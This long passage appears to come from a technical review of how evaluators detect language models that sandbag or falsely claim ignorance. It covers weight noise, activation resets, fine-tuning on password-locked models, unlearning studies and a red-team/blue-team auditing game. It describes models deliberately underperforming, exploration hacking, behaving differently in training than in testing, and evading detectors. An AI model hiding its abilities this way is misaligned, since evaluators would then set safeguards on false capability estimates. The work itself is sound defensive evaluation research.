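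An evaluator can add small random numbers to a model's weights and repeat the test with increasing amounts of this noise. An honest model's score should stay level and then fall, while a sandbagging model's score may rise first. *Sandbag Detection Through Model Impairment* reports such rises in models of several sizes that had been prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag, on multiple-choice tests that included WMDP. The evaluator needs access to the weights but doesn't need to know what triggers the sandbagging.

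A rise in score shows that the model knew the answers only if the new score is clearly above chance. The model that avoids all 160 of the answers it knows gets 10 of 200 questions right. If noise only makes it choose letters at random, its score still rises to about 50. Noise might also stop a model from writing "I don't know" and make it guess, which would give 17 or 18 right answers on the 70 unanswered questions. An evaluator who tries many noise levels should also choose the best one on half the questions and report the score on the other half, because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck.

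If adding noise to a model doesn't raise its score, that is weak evidence of ignorance, because the noise may disrupt the hiding only at levels that also destroy the knowledge. Adding noise to the activations also mostly failed to expose the secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues studied.

### Resetting one direction

If an evaluator can find the part of the activations that makes a model sandbag, changing only that part may work better than adding random noise. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions. Each model answered honestly or sandbagged depending on its prompt, for instance on whether the prompt contained a password.

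The researchers recorded the activations for 40 questions in both conditions. At each layer, they subtracted the average sandbagging activations from the average honest ones to get a direction, *v*, along which the two conditions differ. While the model was sandbagging, they replaced the activations *h* with *h* + (*t* − *h*·*v*)*v*, where *h*·*v* is the current position along *v* and *t* is the average honest position. This changes the position along *v* to *t* and leaves the rest of that layer's activations unchanged.

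Recovery is the share of the lost accuracy that the reset restores. For example, if a model scores 90% when honest, 10% when sandbagging and 86% after the reset, recovery is (86 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 95%. A run counted as a success if a reset at one layer recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy.

| How the researchers made the model sandbag | Successful runs | Median recovery in each model |
|---|---|---|
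| A prompt that asked for wrong answers | 3 of 3 | 85% to 92% |
| Fine-tuning with a password | 12 of 15 | 85% to 100% |
| Reinforcement learning with a sign that a test is under way | 13 of 15 | 93% to 99% |
| A password lock followed by "circuit breaking" | 0 of 15 | 1% to 5% |

Without circuit breaking, the reset succeeded in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%.

The choice of layer matters because early layers add a signal of the intention to sandbag to the activations, and a later layer uses that signal to settle on an answer. If the reset comes too early, a later layer writes the signal again, and if it comes too late, the model has already settled on the wrong answer. In tests by Tan and colleagues, the layer at which the model wrote the signal most strongly predicted the best layer for the reset well (correlation 0.84). In one of the failed runs, the model was still rewriting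 the signal after it had begun to settle on an answer. Resetting a single layer recovered 44% of the lost accuracy in that run, and resetting all the layers in the tested range recovered 95%.

Circuit breaking removes the gap between the mark and the answer. After this training, a missing password makes every middle layer change the activations in many directions at once. Each of these layers alters both the intention and the answer, so resetting one direction at one layer isn't enough. The researchers restored full accuracy by inserting the data that a password would have left in the model's attention system, which moves information between words. Data from a wrong password in the same format also worked, but the method works only on models with a password lock.

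In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) switched off some of the attention heads, the small components that move information in this way. They chose the heads whose activity became least connected to that of their usual group when the model sandbagged. In four models, this recovered more of the hidden ability than switching off the same number of random heads, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were answering honestly.

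Both studies needed examples of the same model answering honestly and examples of it sandbagging. A real evaluator may not have any honest examples, which would need to be on the disputed subject or a closely related one. If the model answers some pathogen questions correctly when they are worded casually, those answers already show that it has been hiding knowledge. The reset could then help the evaluator find out how much more it knows.

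### When the model never works out the answer

The models in these intervention studies gave wrong answers, usually by choosing a multiple-choice letter, so they had probably worked out the right answer first. Undoing the last step could then recover it. A model that writes "I don't know" may stop before working out the answer.

Certain attention heads normally retrieve facts about a person or film and move them to the end of the question, where the model forms its answer. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the "unknown" direction made those heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the person or film. The fact would still be in the weights, but it might never reach the activations that a probe reads. So a probe that finds no answer when the model declines doesn't show that the model is ignorant.

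The evaluator can instead look inside the model at moments when it isn't declining to answer. Shrivastava and Holtzman found information about a country while the model was reading a harmless sentence about that country, when the model had nothing to decline. Asking the model to read proposed answers one at a time also gives it a reason to process the relevant fact.

Changing the activations early enough could make the model retrieve and state the fact. An evaluator could weaken the "unknown" direction, or strengthen the "known" one, while the model reads the question. But when Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "known" direction for Wilson Brown, an invented baseball player, the model made up a date of birth. Correct answers obtained this way are therefore evidence that the model has the knowledge only if there are more of them than it could get by guessing.

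## Fine-tuning the model to see whether it knows

If neither questions nor probes draw correct answers from a model, an evaluator can train it to give them and measure how much its score rises. A few training examples can stop a model from declining to answer, but they can't teach it a field such as virology. A large rise on questions the examples didn't cover therefore suggests that the model already had the knowledge.

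Fine-tuning can also recover knowledge that probes miss. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that probes fail on some models that still output the information when jailbroken.

### Why a few examples don't teach much

Fine-tuning can raise a score by eliciting an ability the model already has or by teaching it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that a model hiding an ability and a model lacking it can get the same score before training. The examples have to supply more information to teach an ability than to elicit one. Twenty worked answers about failed virus cultures can show a model that it should answer and in what style, but they can't supply the answers to 50 other questions unless those answers follow from the examples.

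Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, found that training a model on some facts did little to improve its answers about others. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the code numbers of 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue in which "mitochondrion", for example, is GO:0005739, and tested it on 400 other terms. Of the 379 codes it had originally got wrong, only 5.8% became right at any point in 20 passes through the training data. Improvement was more common for terms on which the model had "latent knowledge", meaning that it had produced the right code in at least one of 50 random attempts before training. Code numbers are nearly arbitrary, though, whereas one fact in virology can suggest another, so training on some virology facts would probably improve answers about others more.

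The model also learned facts faster when it had latent knowledge of them. When Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained it on the codes for 800 terms from a catalogue of symptoms, it needed an average of 2.9 passes to learn the codes it had latent knowledge of and 11.4 to learn the others. But by the end of training, it had learned 70% of the codes for which it had shown no latent knowledge. An evaluator therefore can't test a model on the facts used to train it, since an ignorant model would learn most of them too.

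### The procedure

The evaluator needs the model's weights, or a developer willing to do the training. The test has five steps:

1. **Measure the starting point.** Give the model the disputed questions without letting it decline. Otherwise a rise in the score might show only that it now guesses.
2. **Choose the examples.** Take questions from the disputed subject, including some that the model declined, and write full, correct answers. No example should give away the answer to a test question. Deeb and Roger's standard is that someone who knew all the other facts still couldn't tell whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949.
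3. **Train.** Try several training settings and choose between them on a separate set of questions.
4. **Test on questions left out of the training**, again without letting the model decline.
5. **Repeat everything on controls**, with the same number of settings.

For the 70 claims of ignorance about pathogens, the evaluator could make five groups of 14, train on four groups and test on the fifth, then start again from the original model with a different group left out. After five rounds, every question has served once as a test. The results might look like this invented example:

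| | Right before training | Right after training |
|---|---|---|
| Model under test, pathogen questions | 19 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Model known to lack the knowledge, same questions | 18 of 70 | 22 of 70 |
| Model under test, questions about made-up facts | 17 of 70 | 20 of 70 |

The control model shows how much a model can learn from the examples. The made-up facts, such as the properties of imaginary virus strains, show how much the model gains by getting used to the test, since nobody could know those answers. Neither effect explains a gain of 28. After training, the gap between the two models on the pathogen questions is more than four standard errors. The new answers also raise the model's exam total above the developer's 60% threshold.

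Training only on the 88 questions that the model already answers correctly can't teach it anything new, but it may not stop the model from hiding its answers to other questions, because it isn't hiding these. One of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models failed on purpose only at hacking puzzles, and training it on examples from other tasks barely changed its score on the puzzles.

### The password-locked models

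The main evidence for this method comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), which introduced password-locked models to test when fine-tuning recovers an ability that prompts don't reveal.

To lock a model, the researchers trained it on two answers to each problem. When the password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", appeared before and after the problem, the model learned to give a strong answer. Otherwise it learned to copy the answer of a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B. Four-fifths of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, which taught the model to respond to the exact sentence rather than to any odd text. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters. Their tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with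 code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the strong performance without the password. On tasks that call for long answers, one good example was often enough to recover most of it, and 512 examples weren't much better than four. On MMLU, recovery took a few hundred examples. They suggest this is because a single-letter answer gives the model less information than a full one and is easier to memorise. An evaluator with few examples should therefore write out the reasoning behind each answer about a pathogen, not just the right option.

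Training on examples from one subject also unlocked abilities in others. A model trained on 512 examples from one area of mathematics did as well in the other areas as a model trained on all of them. When a model was locked on both code and mathematics, training on either raised its score on the other. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were less secure to begin with, and on MMLU the effect varied by subject. Greenblatt and colleagues interpret this to mean that telling the truth in general stays more prominent in the model than telling the truth about a particular subject, such as biology. Taylor and colleagues' hacking-puzzle model suggests that training on some tasks may not always unlock others, but in that case the examples came from tasks on which the model wasn't hiding anything.

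Models that had learned to solve problems well in English and badly in Spanish, or the other way round, were just as easy to unlock as models locked with a password. Greenblatt and colleagues also built tiny models that applied simple functions to strings of numbers. The ones locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as the ones locked by later fine-tuning. Knowledge that a model has learned to hide throughout its main training may therefore be harder to recover than these experiments suggest.

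In two of the four tasks, a locked model scored slightly higher after training on the weak model's bad answers. Almost any further training may loosen a lock, so a small rise in score is weak evidence of what the examples contributed.

### When nobody can supply good answers

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their performance with the password, no matter how many examples they were trained on. The researchers say this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for weapons and cyberattack skills, because those tests used examples written by an earlier Claude.

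Checking an answer is often easier than writing one, especially for code. In that case, an evaluator can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its successful attempts. In the simplest version that Greenblatt and colleagues tried, the model made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds, and after each round it trained on the best 64, which were picked by software.

How well this works depends on how often the model succeeds at the start. If 10% of its attempts are right, a round yields about 64 right answers, enough to fill the training set. If 1% are right, a round yields only about six, and the other 58 training examples are failures picked at random. On code and code critiques, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability when the weak answers were good enough. It did much worse on mathematics, where models that copied Pythia-1B almost never got a problem right.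 Models that had learned to write random text when the password was missing mostly didn't improve.

The two kinds of training can make up for each other's weaknesses. Training on mediocre examples gets the model to make real attempts but also teaches it the examples' mistakes. Reinforcement learning isn't limited by the quality of the examples, but it works only if the model already gets some answers right. Training on a few mediocre examples and then switching to reinforcement learning often reached a high score in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. Greenblatt and colleagues found that the combination worked better when they stopped the first stage early, before the model's score on other questions had peaked.

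Later work supports the basic finding. Taylor and colleagues unlocked all their sandbagging models with a single correct example per task. They report that Hofstätter and colleagues unlocked similar models with few examples in *The Elicitation Game* (2025).

### From bad answers to "I don't know"

The password-locked models gave bad answers, so these results may not carry over to a model that claims ignorance. Giving a stock reply like "I don't know" is a simpler behavior than imitating a weaker model and may be easier to train away, but the answers that replace it may be wrong. An honest model will also start guessing after training on 20 examples of confident answers, so the procedure counts only right answers.

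Training a model to stop refusing isn't a substitute. When Taylor and colleagues trained their models to help with harmful requests, refusals fell to almost zero, but none of the sandbagging models did better on the capability tests, and most scores got worse. Earlier studies had succeeded by training on examples closer to the tests.

Research on unlearning offers a closer match, because some methods train a model to say that it doesn't know about a subject. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, taught Qwen3-VL-8B about invented people, each with a photograph and a biography, and then tried to make it forget some of them. One part of their method teaches the model to say the information is unavailable, and another makes the right answer less likely. They also tested versions with one part missing. On four-option questions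 about the people to be forgotten, the original model got 62% right.

| Version | Right when it may decline | Right when it must choose | Quality of its admissions of ignorance (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5% | 16% | 4.4 |
| Trained to claim ignorance, answers not suppressed | 43% | 50% | 4.1 |
| Answers suppressed, not trained to claim ignorance | 53% | 58% | 1.1 |

The version in the second row makes false claims of ignorance. When asked an open question, it plausibly says that the information isn't available, but it picks the right answer half the time when it has to choose. After correcting for guessing with the earlier formula, it still knows about a third of the answers, compared with about half for the original model. A developer who looked only at the replies to open questions would think that the training had worked.

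The full method's 16% is so far below the 25% expected from guessing that it could be mistaken for deliberate avoidance. But Chen and colleagues found no way of exploiting the model's preferences that reliably beat chance, and accuracy was 28% when each answer was tried in every position. An evaluator who finds a score below chance should rotate the options before concluding that the model is hiding something.

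A model can also learn to reason its way to a false claim of ignorance. *R-TOFU* (2025) compares ways of making reasoning models forget a subject. Training on reasoning that led plausibly to uncertainty worked best, with an average score of 0.60, compared with 0.48 for training on a flat "I don't know" inside the reasoning. If a model trained this way searches for an answer in its chain of thought and fails to find one, that is poor evidence that it doesn't know the answer.

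*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that a version of Llama 2 trained to say "I don't know" about a set of facts quickly recovered them in fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning used those same facts, so it could have taught the model the facts again.

### Hidden or removed

Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining a model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on the others. They count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning contain no information about it. They write this as I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where *Y* is the right answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, but if retraining on other facts brings an answer back, the weights must have contained it.

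Researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. One trained the model to make the correct text less likely, another scrambled its activations on the subject, and the third trained it on wrong answers. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events and questions from WMDP. For each set of facts, the researchers retrained the unlearned model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on another 157. They did the same with the original model, so that practice with the format would help both equally. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test questions divided by the original's. For knowledge from the model's main training, it was at least 88% with every method that left other abilities nearly intact, which indicates that these methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

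To check that the retraining questions didn't give away the answers, Deeb and Roger used randomly generated people with random birth years. A model that had never seen these people reached at most 31% accuracy across all the retraining settings they tried, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. This can be fairly compared with the other models' results, which are also the best each model reached.

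Retraining worked less well when the researchers had taught the model the birthdays by fine-tuning before applying unlearning. With two of the three methods, it recovered less than 35% of the model's accuracy. The researchers suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is shallow and easier to remove, so evaluators should be careful with test results from models that learned their secret in a short round of fine-tuning, as many model organisms do.

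A model might also deny knowing only certain facts while answering similar questions freely. To imitate this, Deeb and Roger stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers, then trained the second half to hide some of them. The model's accuracy was 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on the rest. Retraining it on some of the hidden birthdays quickly raised its accuracy on the other hidden ones to 83%. Deeb and Roger expect this retraining test to fail if a model hides each fact in a different part of the network. The test also works better for separate facts than for skills such as programming, because examples of a skill inevitably teach the model something about what is being tested.

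Other studies have recovered knowledge by retraining on fewer of the forgotten facts, or on none. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrained Llama 3.2 on 10% or 30% of the facts it had been made to forget and recovered a substantial part of the rest. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the same effect with harmless training data that contains none of the target facts. *BLUR* (2025) reports that such data always had some effect, and that data closer to the forgotten subject had more. One of the training sets *BLUR* used for the biology questions in WMDP was general college biology. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that even unrelated data could restore almost all of the original performance.

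An evaluator can first train the model on general biology or on text about an unrelated subject. If the model's score on pathogen questions then rises well above the controls, the training can't have taught it the answers. If the score doesn't rise, the evaluator can train the model on examples from the disputed subject, which are more likely to reveal hidden knowledge but need stricter controls.

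None of Deeb and Roger's three methods taught the model to claim ignorance. The obvious next experiment is to train a model to say "I don't know" about a subject it learned in its main training, then retrain it on some of the facts and test it on the rest.

### Models that never saw the material

To interpret a model's gains, an evaluator also needs to know what fine-tuning does to a truly ignorant model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. Their strictest filter removed about 8% to 9% of the data. The filtering didn't reduce the models' general knowledge.

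To test whether the filtered models did badly on WMDP only because they had had less practice with biology exams, the researchers trained one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that might teach biology research. Its score on WMDP's biology questions rose from 33.9% to 35.8%. The same training raised an unfiltered model's score from 43.6% to 45.6%. Practice with the format therefore raised each score by about two percentage points, compared with the 40-point rise that 28 extra right answers out of 70 would give the invented model.

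Similarly, training on Wikipedia text didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that suppresses such knowledge after training. The filtered models also held up well against 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the forbidden subjects, while most other safeguards fail within a few hundred steps. Enough text would eventually teach any model the subject, but 20 or even 600 examples are tiny by comparison. This supports the method's assumption that so few examples can't teach a model the subject.

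*Deep Ignorance* also shows how a test can exaggerate what a model knows. Three other models correctly answered 405 of WMDP's biology questions from the answer options alone. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions before making the comparison above. They also added false statements about biological threats to the training data, expecting this to make the filtered models even less knowledgeable. On some tests it raised the models' scores instead, perhaps because they became better at spotting plausible options. Before fine-tuning, an evaluator should remove questions that models can answer from the options alone, or use open-ended questions.

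These models are small by current standards and had no chat training, so a much larger model might respond differently. A developer that filters its own training data could build a better control by training a small unfiltered model alongside a filtered one and fine-tuning both.

### Honest models also improve

Even with good controls, a moderate gain is hard to interpret. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, training on one example raised an honest model's score on graduate-level science questions by ten percentage points, and the auditors wrongly continued to suspect it. Another honest model gained ten points on a set of reasoning tasks, whether the example came from those tasks or from programming. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% because the example taught them a winning sequence and the opponent always made the same moves.

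The gain from fine-tuning can also overstate how much ability a model was hiding. Training the hacking-puzzle model on one example raised its score by 35 points, but giving it the password raised the score by only 13, so part of the gain from training must have come from something other than removing the sandbagging.

An honest model that improves on science questions after fine-tuning on one example probably had the knowledge but wasn't using it well. The improvement still matters for safeguards, because a user could fine-tune an open-weight model in the same way.

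Training only some of a model's weights may help to distinguish behaviours it already has from those it is learning. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a random fraction of the weights that fine-tuning would normally adjust, usually 3% to 25%, and compared the effect with that of training all of them. Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, though ordinary prompts rarely show this. Training 5% of the weights on examples of such claims had 64% of the full effect. The same measure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in the model. Training all the weights taught the model all three behaviours, and the difference disappeared.

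Kane and colleagues studied habits rather than knowledge, and they didn't compare their method with others in a realistic audit. To adapt the method to test knowledge, an evaluator could train 5% of the weights on disputed pathogen questions, do the same with made-up facts, and test on questions left out of each set. Answering at all is also a habit, so the evaluator would again have to measure accuracy. Nobody appears to have tried this with claims of ignorance.

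### When fine-tuning finds nothing

If the score doesn't rise, the model may be ignorant, or the training may have failed. Fine-tuning can also damage knowledge. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that their model lost some codes it had known, and that this was more likely for terms left out of the training. An evaluator should therefore check that the model still does well on harmless questions it could answer before.

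Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that can tell training from use might answer correctly in training, on tasks with easily checked answers, and keep underperforming elsewhere, so that the training never changes its behaviour in the test. But a model that cooperates in training reveals what it knows. The evaluator can record the probability the model assigns to each correct answer when it first sees the example, before that example has changed any weights. If the model does well on those first encounters and badly on the test, it has shown that it had the knowledge. Making the test questions look like the training examples also makes it harder for the model to tell the two apart.

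Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model gives. If a right answer never comes up, the model gets no reward, and its score stays low however long the training runs. This can happen because the model is ignorant, because it has a strong habit of declining, or because it avoids right answers on purpose, which researchers call exploration hacking. A flat score is therefore weak evidence of ignorance after reinforcement learning alone, but much stronger evidence after training on good examples, particularly if the same examples unlock a password-locked model of similar size that is known to have the knowledge.

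## Combining the results and reporting a verdict

An evaluator who uses several of these methods will often get conflicting results. The best test so far of whether people can reach a correct verdict from such results is the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues published in December 2025. One team hid sandbagging models among honest ones, and another had to find them. The second team misjudged four of the five, and still misjudged three once it could train the models.

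### The auditing game

The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. A red team of three or four people built the models and chose the tests. A blue team of the same size acted as the evaluators and didn't know how the red team had made any of the models.

The rules penalized false accusations as well as missed sandbaggers. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% sure that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and at most 50% sure that each honest one was. It also had to support every accusation with evidence that a referee found reasonably clear.

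In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. In the second, it had another 80 and could also fine-tune the models. It could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be honest, but not with the other four. Its confidence that each model was sandbagging changed as follows:

| Model | What the red team had made | First phase | Second phase |
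|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger: a 70-billion-parameter Llama that imitates Llama-3.1-8B on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger: the same large Llama, failing only hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switches language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest: a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

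In the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak. It reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its verdict on Oak was partly luck. The blue team was only 75% sure that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking puzzles, which was correct, and 92% sure that it was also sandbagging on a set of reasoning tasks, which it wasn't. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team probably exaggerated its confidence to meet the 90% rule.

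Training corrected the verdict on Cedar, whose scores jumped after fine-tuning on a single correct answer. One correct answer was enough to restore the full ability of both sandbagging models, but the researchers showed this for Oak only after the game. During the game, the blue team ran out of time to prepare an example from the hacking puzzles, so it tried examples from other tests. Oak didn't improve on the puzzles, and the team wrongly became less suspicious of it.

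The blue team had done better in an earlier practice round, when it caught one of two sandbagging models and accused none of the three honest ones. The honest models in that round had no odd habits to mislead the team, and at least one of the sandbagging models sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes.

### How honest models came under suspicion

The blue team based most of its first-phase verdicts on how models responded to prompts. It tried 16 system prompts, including some, such as Bible verses, that should not have helped an honest model. Honest models improved with these anyway, often by more than Cedar did. Different models responded to different prompts, so the blue team could not use the small honest model to judge how much improvement was normal.

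Transcripts were misleading too. An AI agent that compared them reported that Baobab's score of 49.9% on graduate-level science questions was suspiciously close to half. The blue team distrusted Yew partly because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. Yew was the honest comparison model with extra layers that did nothing, but the layers made it look larger, so the blue team expected more of it.

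The deception probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, and the blue team would have done somewhat better if it had relied on them. But the team had reasons to doubt the probes, which also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and made Maple look deceptive because the team had compared it with too few ordinary conversations.

The methods the researchers tried after the game had similar problems. Adding noise to the weights raised scores by about 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and about 4% where it wasn't, but the difference wasn't consistent. When the researchers broke down the activations of ordinary Llama 3.3 70B into features, the most active feature during the tests was about refusing an unethical request, although the model hadn't refused anything.

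A confession from Cedar wouldn't have settled the matter either. The red team had made Cedar from Llama 3.3 70B and taught it to imitate a weaker model on evaluations, but Cooney and colleagues found that ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely agrees that its training taught it to do this.

### What the game leaves open

The red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about whether to do it, and their chains of thought contained no plan to find. Taylor and colleagues say a model that does reason about sandbagging might be easier to catch, or harder if it adapts to the evaluator's methods. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag on their own. Every test had clear right answers, and both sandbagging models came from the same base model. Ten models across the two rounds and a single blue team are too few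 to give reliable error rates for any method.

Neither sandbagging model specialised in claiming ignorance. In one transcript, a user lists some possessions, including five trombones, and asks how many are musical instruments. With its password, Cedar correctly answers 11. Without it, Cedar counts the trombones as one, adds up wrongly and answers eight, much like the weaker model it imitates. A model that wrote "I don't know" would have stood out more, but the blue team would still have had to work out whether it really didn't know.

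The game was harder than a real evaluation because the blue team couldn't try to identify the models the red team had started from, whereas a developer has earlier versions of its own model and knows what was in the training data. But it was also easier in one way, because a detector that catches a fixed sandbagging model can miss one trained against it, as Soopal and colleagues found.

### What a positive result is worth

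Suppose 5% of models like the one under test are sandbagging. Suppose also that a test catches 67% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest models, as the consistency check of Lin and colleagues did. Out of 2,000 such models, 100 would be sandbagging, and the test would flag 67 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 1,900 honest models. Of the 162 flagged models, 67, or 41%, would be sandbagging, so a flagged model would more likely be honest than sandbagging.

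The calculation is quicker with odds. The odds before the test are 5 to 95, or 1/19. A positive result multiplies them by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate:

1/19 × 0.67/0.05 = 0.71

Odds of 0.71 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.71/1.71, which is again about 41%.

The 5% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. With a starting estimate of 1%, a positive result gives 12%, and with 20% it gives 77%. An evaluator should therefore write down the starting estimate before running the test, along with the reasons for it, such as how earlier versions behaved and whether the developer filtered the training data. Evidence used to set the starting estimate can't count again later. For example, if the evaluator raised the estimate because the model declines pathogen questions more often than laboratory ones, that gap can't also count as a new finding.

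### What a second test adds

If a second test has the same rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, two positive results are strong evidence. Continuing with the 2,000 models:

| Results | Sandbagging models | Honest models | Chance of sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test positive | 67 | 95 | 41% |
| First test negative | 33 | 1,805 | 2% |
| Both positive, unrelated mistakes | 45 | 5 | 90% |
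| First positive, second negative | 22 | 90 | 20% |
| Both positive, shared flaw | 45 | 38 | 54% |

In the last row, the second test flags 40% of the honest models that the first test wrongly flagged, instead of 5%, which could easily happen. A reader might find Baobab's double negatives suspicious, and a probe reacts to them too, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lin and colleagues found another likely shared flaw when they had a language model rate how suspicious answers looked. It tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious (the correlation between correctness and suspicion was −0.66). If two tests react to wrong answers, both would flag an honest model that was bad at the subject.

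A second test is most useful if it fails in different circumstances from the first. For example, the response-pattern test of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues largely misses models that hold back on every question, but their comparison with an earlier estimate of ability can detect those models. Passing both tests is therefore stronger evidence that a model isn't hiding abilities than passing the same test twice.

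Running many tests and counting any positive result is a mistake. An honest model has a 95% chance of passing one test with a 5% false-positive rate, but a 36% chance of passing all of 20 unrelated ones. The blue team could try 16 prompts on each model across several tests, so some surprising improvements were almost inevitable. To avoid false positives, the evaluator should decide in advance which results will count and how large they must be.

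All these figures depend on rates from studies of wrong answers, and those rates may be much worse for claims of ignorance. The consistency check, for example, has little to detect in a model that always says "I don't know". If the check caught only 10% of such models and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones, a positive result would raise the chance of sandbagging from 5% to just under 10%, and a negative result would leave it at almost 5%. The false-positive rates are also uncertain, because researchers have often measured them on few honest models. *Introspection Adapters* gives this as one reason for not claiming that its method detects sandbagging.

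Right answers are stronger evidence than a result from any of these detectors. In the earlier example, the 45 right answers on the retest show that some of the model's claims of ignorance were false, however rare sandbagging is. They don't show why the model made those claims.

### Proving concealment or drawing out the ability

The evaluator can therefore try to prove that the model is hiding an ability. Alternatively, the evaluator can try to elicit the model's full ability, whatever was holding it back, and base the safeguards on the result.

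Taylor and colleagues recommend the second in the short term because proving concealment requires telling sandbagging models apart from honest ones that also improve with training, whereas elicitation only has to ensure that no model underperforms. In the game, a ten-point improvement in an honest model led to a false accusation. A developer choosing safeguards would have found the same improvement useful, because it showed that the model could do better than its first score suggested.

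The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. An evaluator who draws out too much ability may cause a developer to apply stricter safeguards than the model needs, which burdens honest biologists. An evaluator who wrongly concludes that a model is deceptive may cause the developer to retrain or withdraw it, and to doubt every other result.

But elicitation isn't always possible. Nobody can write example answers for research that no one has done, and some answers about weapons would be dangerous to write down. Training a reasoning model on another model's answers may disrupt the way it reasons. Reinforcement learning can replace the written answers only if someone can judge the model's attempts. If the evaluator has to train a model like Oak on other tasks instead, the model can keep hiding the ability being tested.

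The case for detection is strongest when the developer can't trust the elicited score. A model that cooperates in training but underperforms elsewhere would defeat elicitation, and the score alone wouldn't reveal this. Taylor and colleagues add that the world needs evidence of whether sandbagging is happening at all, so that developers can coordinate a response. Detection also has a practical use, because if a model has hidden its knowledge of pathogens to avoid restrictions, developers should recheck its low score in cyberattack tests and the scores of other models from the same training process.

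When deciding on safeguards, a developer should start with elicitation. If the elicited score is above the threshold, the developer needs stronger safeguards and can introduce them before determining whether the model hid its abilities deliberately. If the score stays low, evidence about concealment is essential for judging whether to believe it. Whatever the score, a developer that finds many false claims of ignorance should investigate their cause.

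### From patterns of results to a verdict

The following table assumes that the evaluator has checked the answer key and the software, and has run the fine-tuning test with its controls.

| Pattern of results | Verdict | What to assume when choosing safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores at chance when it has to answer. Fine-tuning helps it no more than it helps a model known to lack the knowledge, and the same examples unlock a password-locked model. | Real ignorance | The model lacks the knowledge |
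| The model answers correctly when it has to, or after fine-tuning. It avoids the same subjects in ordinary conversation, and warnings about a high score make no difference. | Trained refusal | The model has the highest ability it showed |
| The model answers correctly in some settings. It declines or picks wrong options when a high score would bring restrictions, but not when a low score would. | Probable concealment | The model has at least the highest ability it showed, and its other scores may be too low |
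| The model scores at chance when it has to answer, and the evaluator couldn't fine-tune it, or the training failed on the password-locked model too. | Undecided | The model may have the knowledge |

The verdict "real ignorance" has the most conditions because it is the only one that can justify weaker safeguards. Evidence that the developer removed the subject from the training data would support it. Failing a single retest wouldn't be enough, since a model that knows the material can still pick answers at random on a multiple-choice test.

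An overcautious model would produce much the same results as one trained to refuse, except that it would also decline difficult questions on harmless subjects. The two models would need different retraining but the same safeguards.

The third verdict is only "probable" because a model might be playing along with what looks like a story about an evaluation. A score far below chance on the retest also points towards concealment, provided the score stays that low when the evaluator rotates the answer options.

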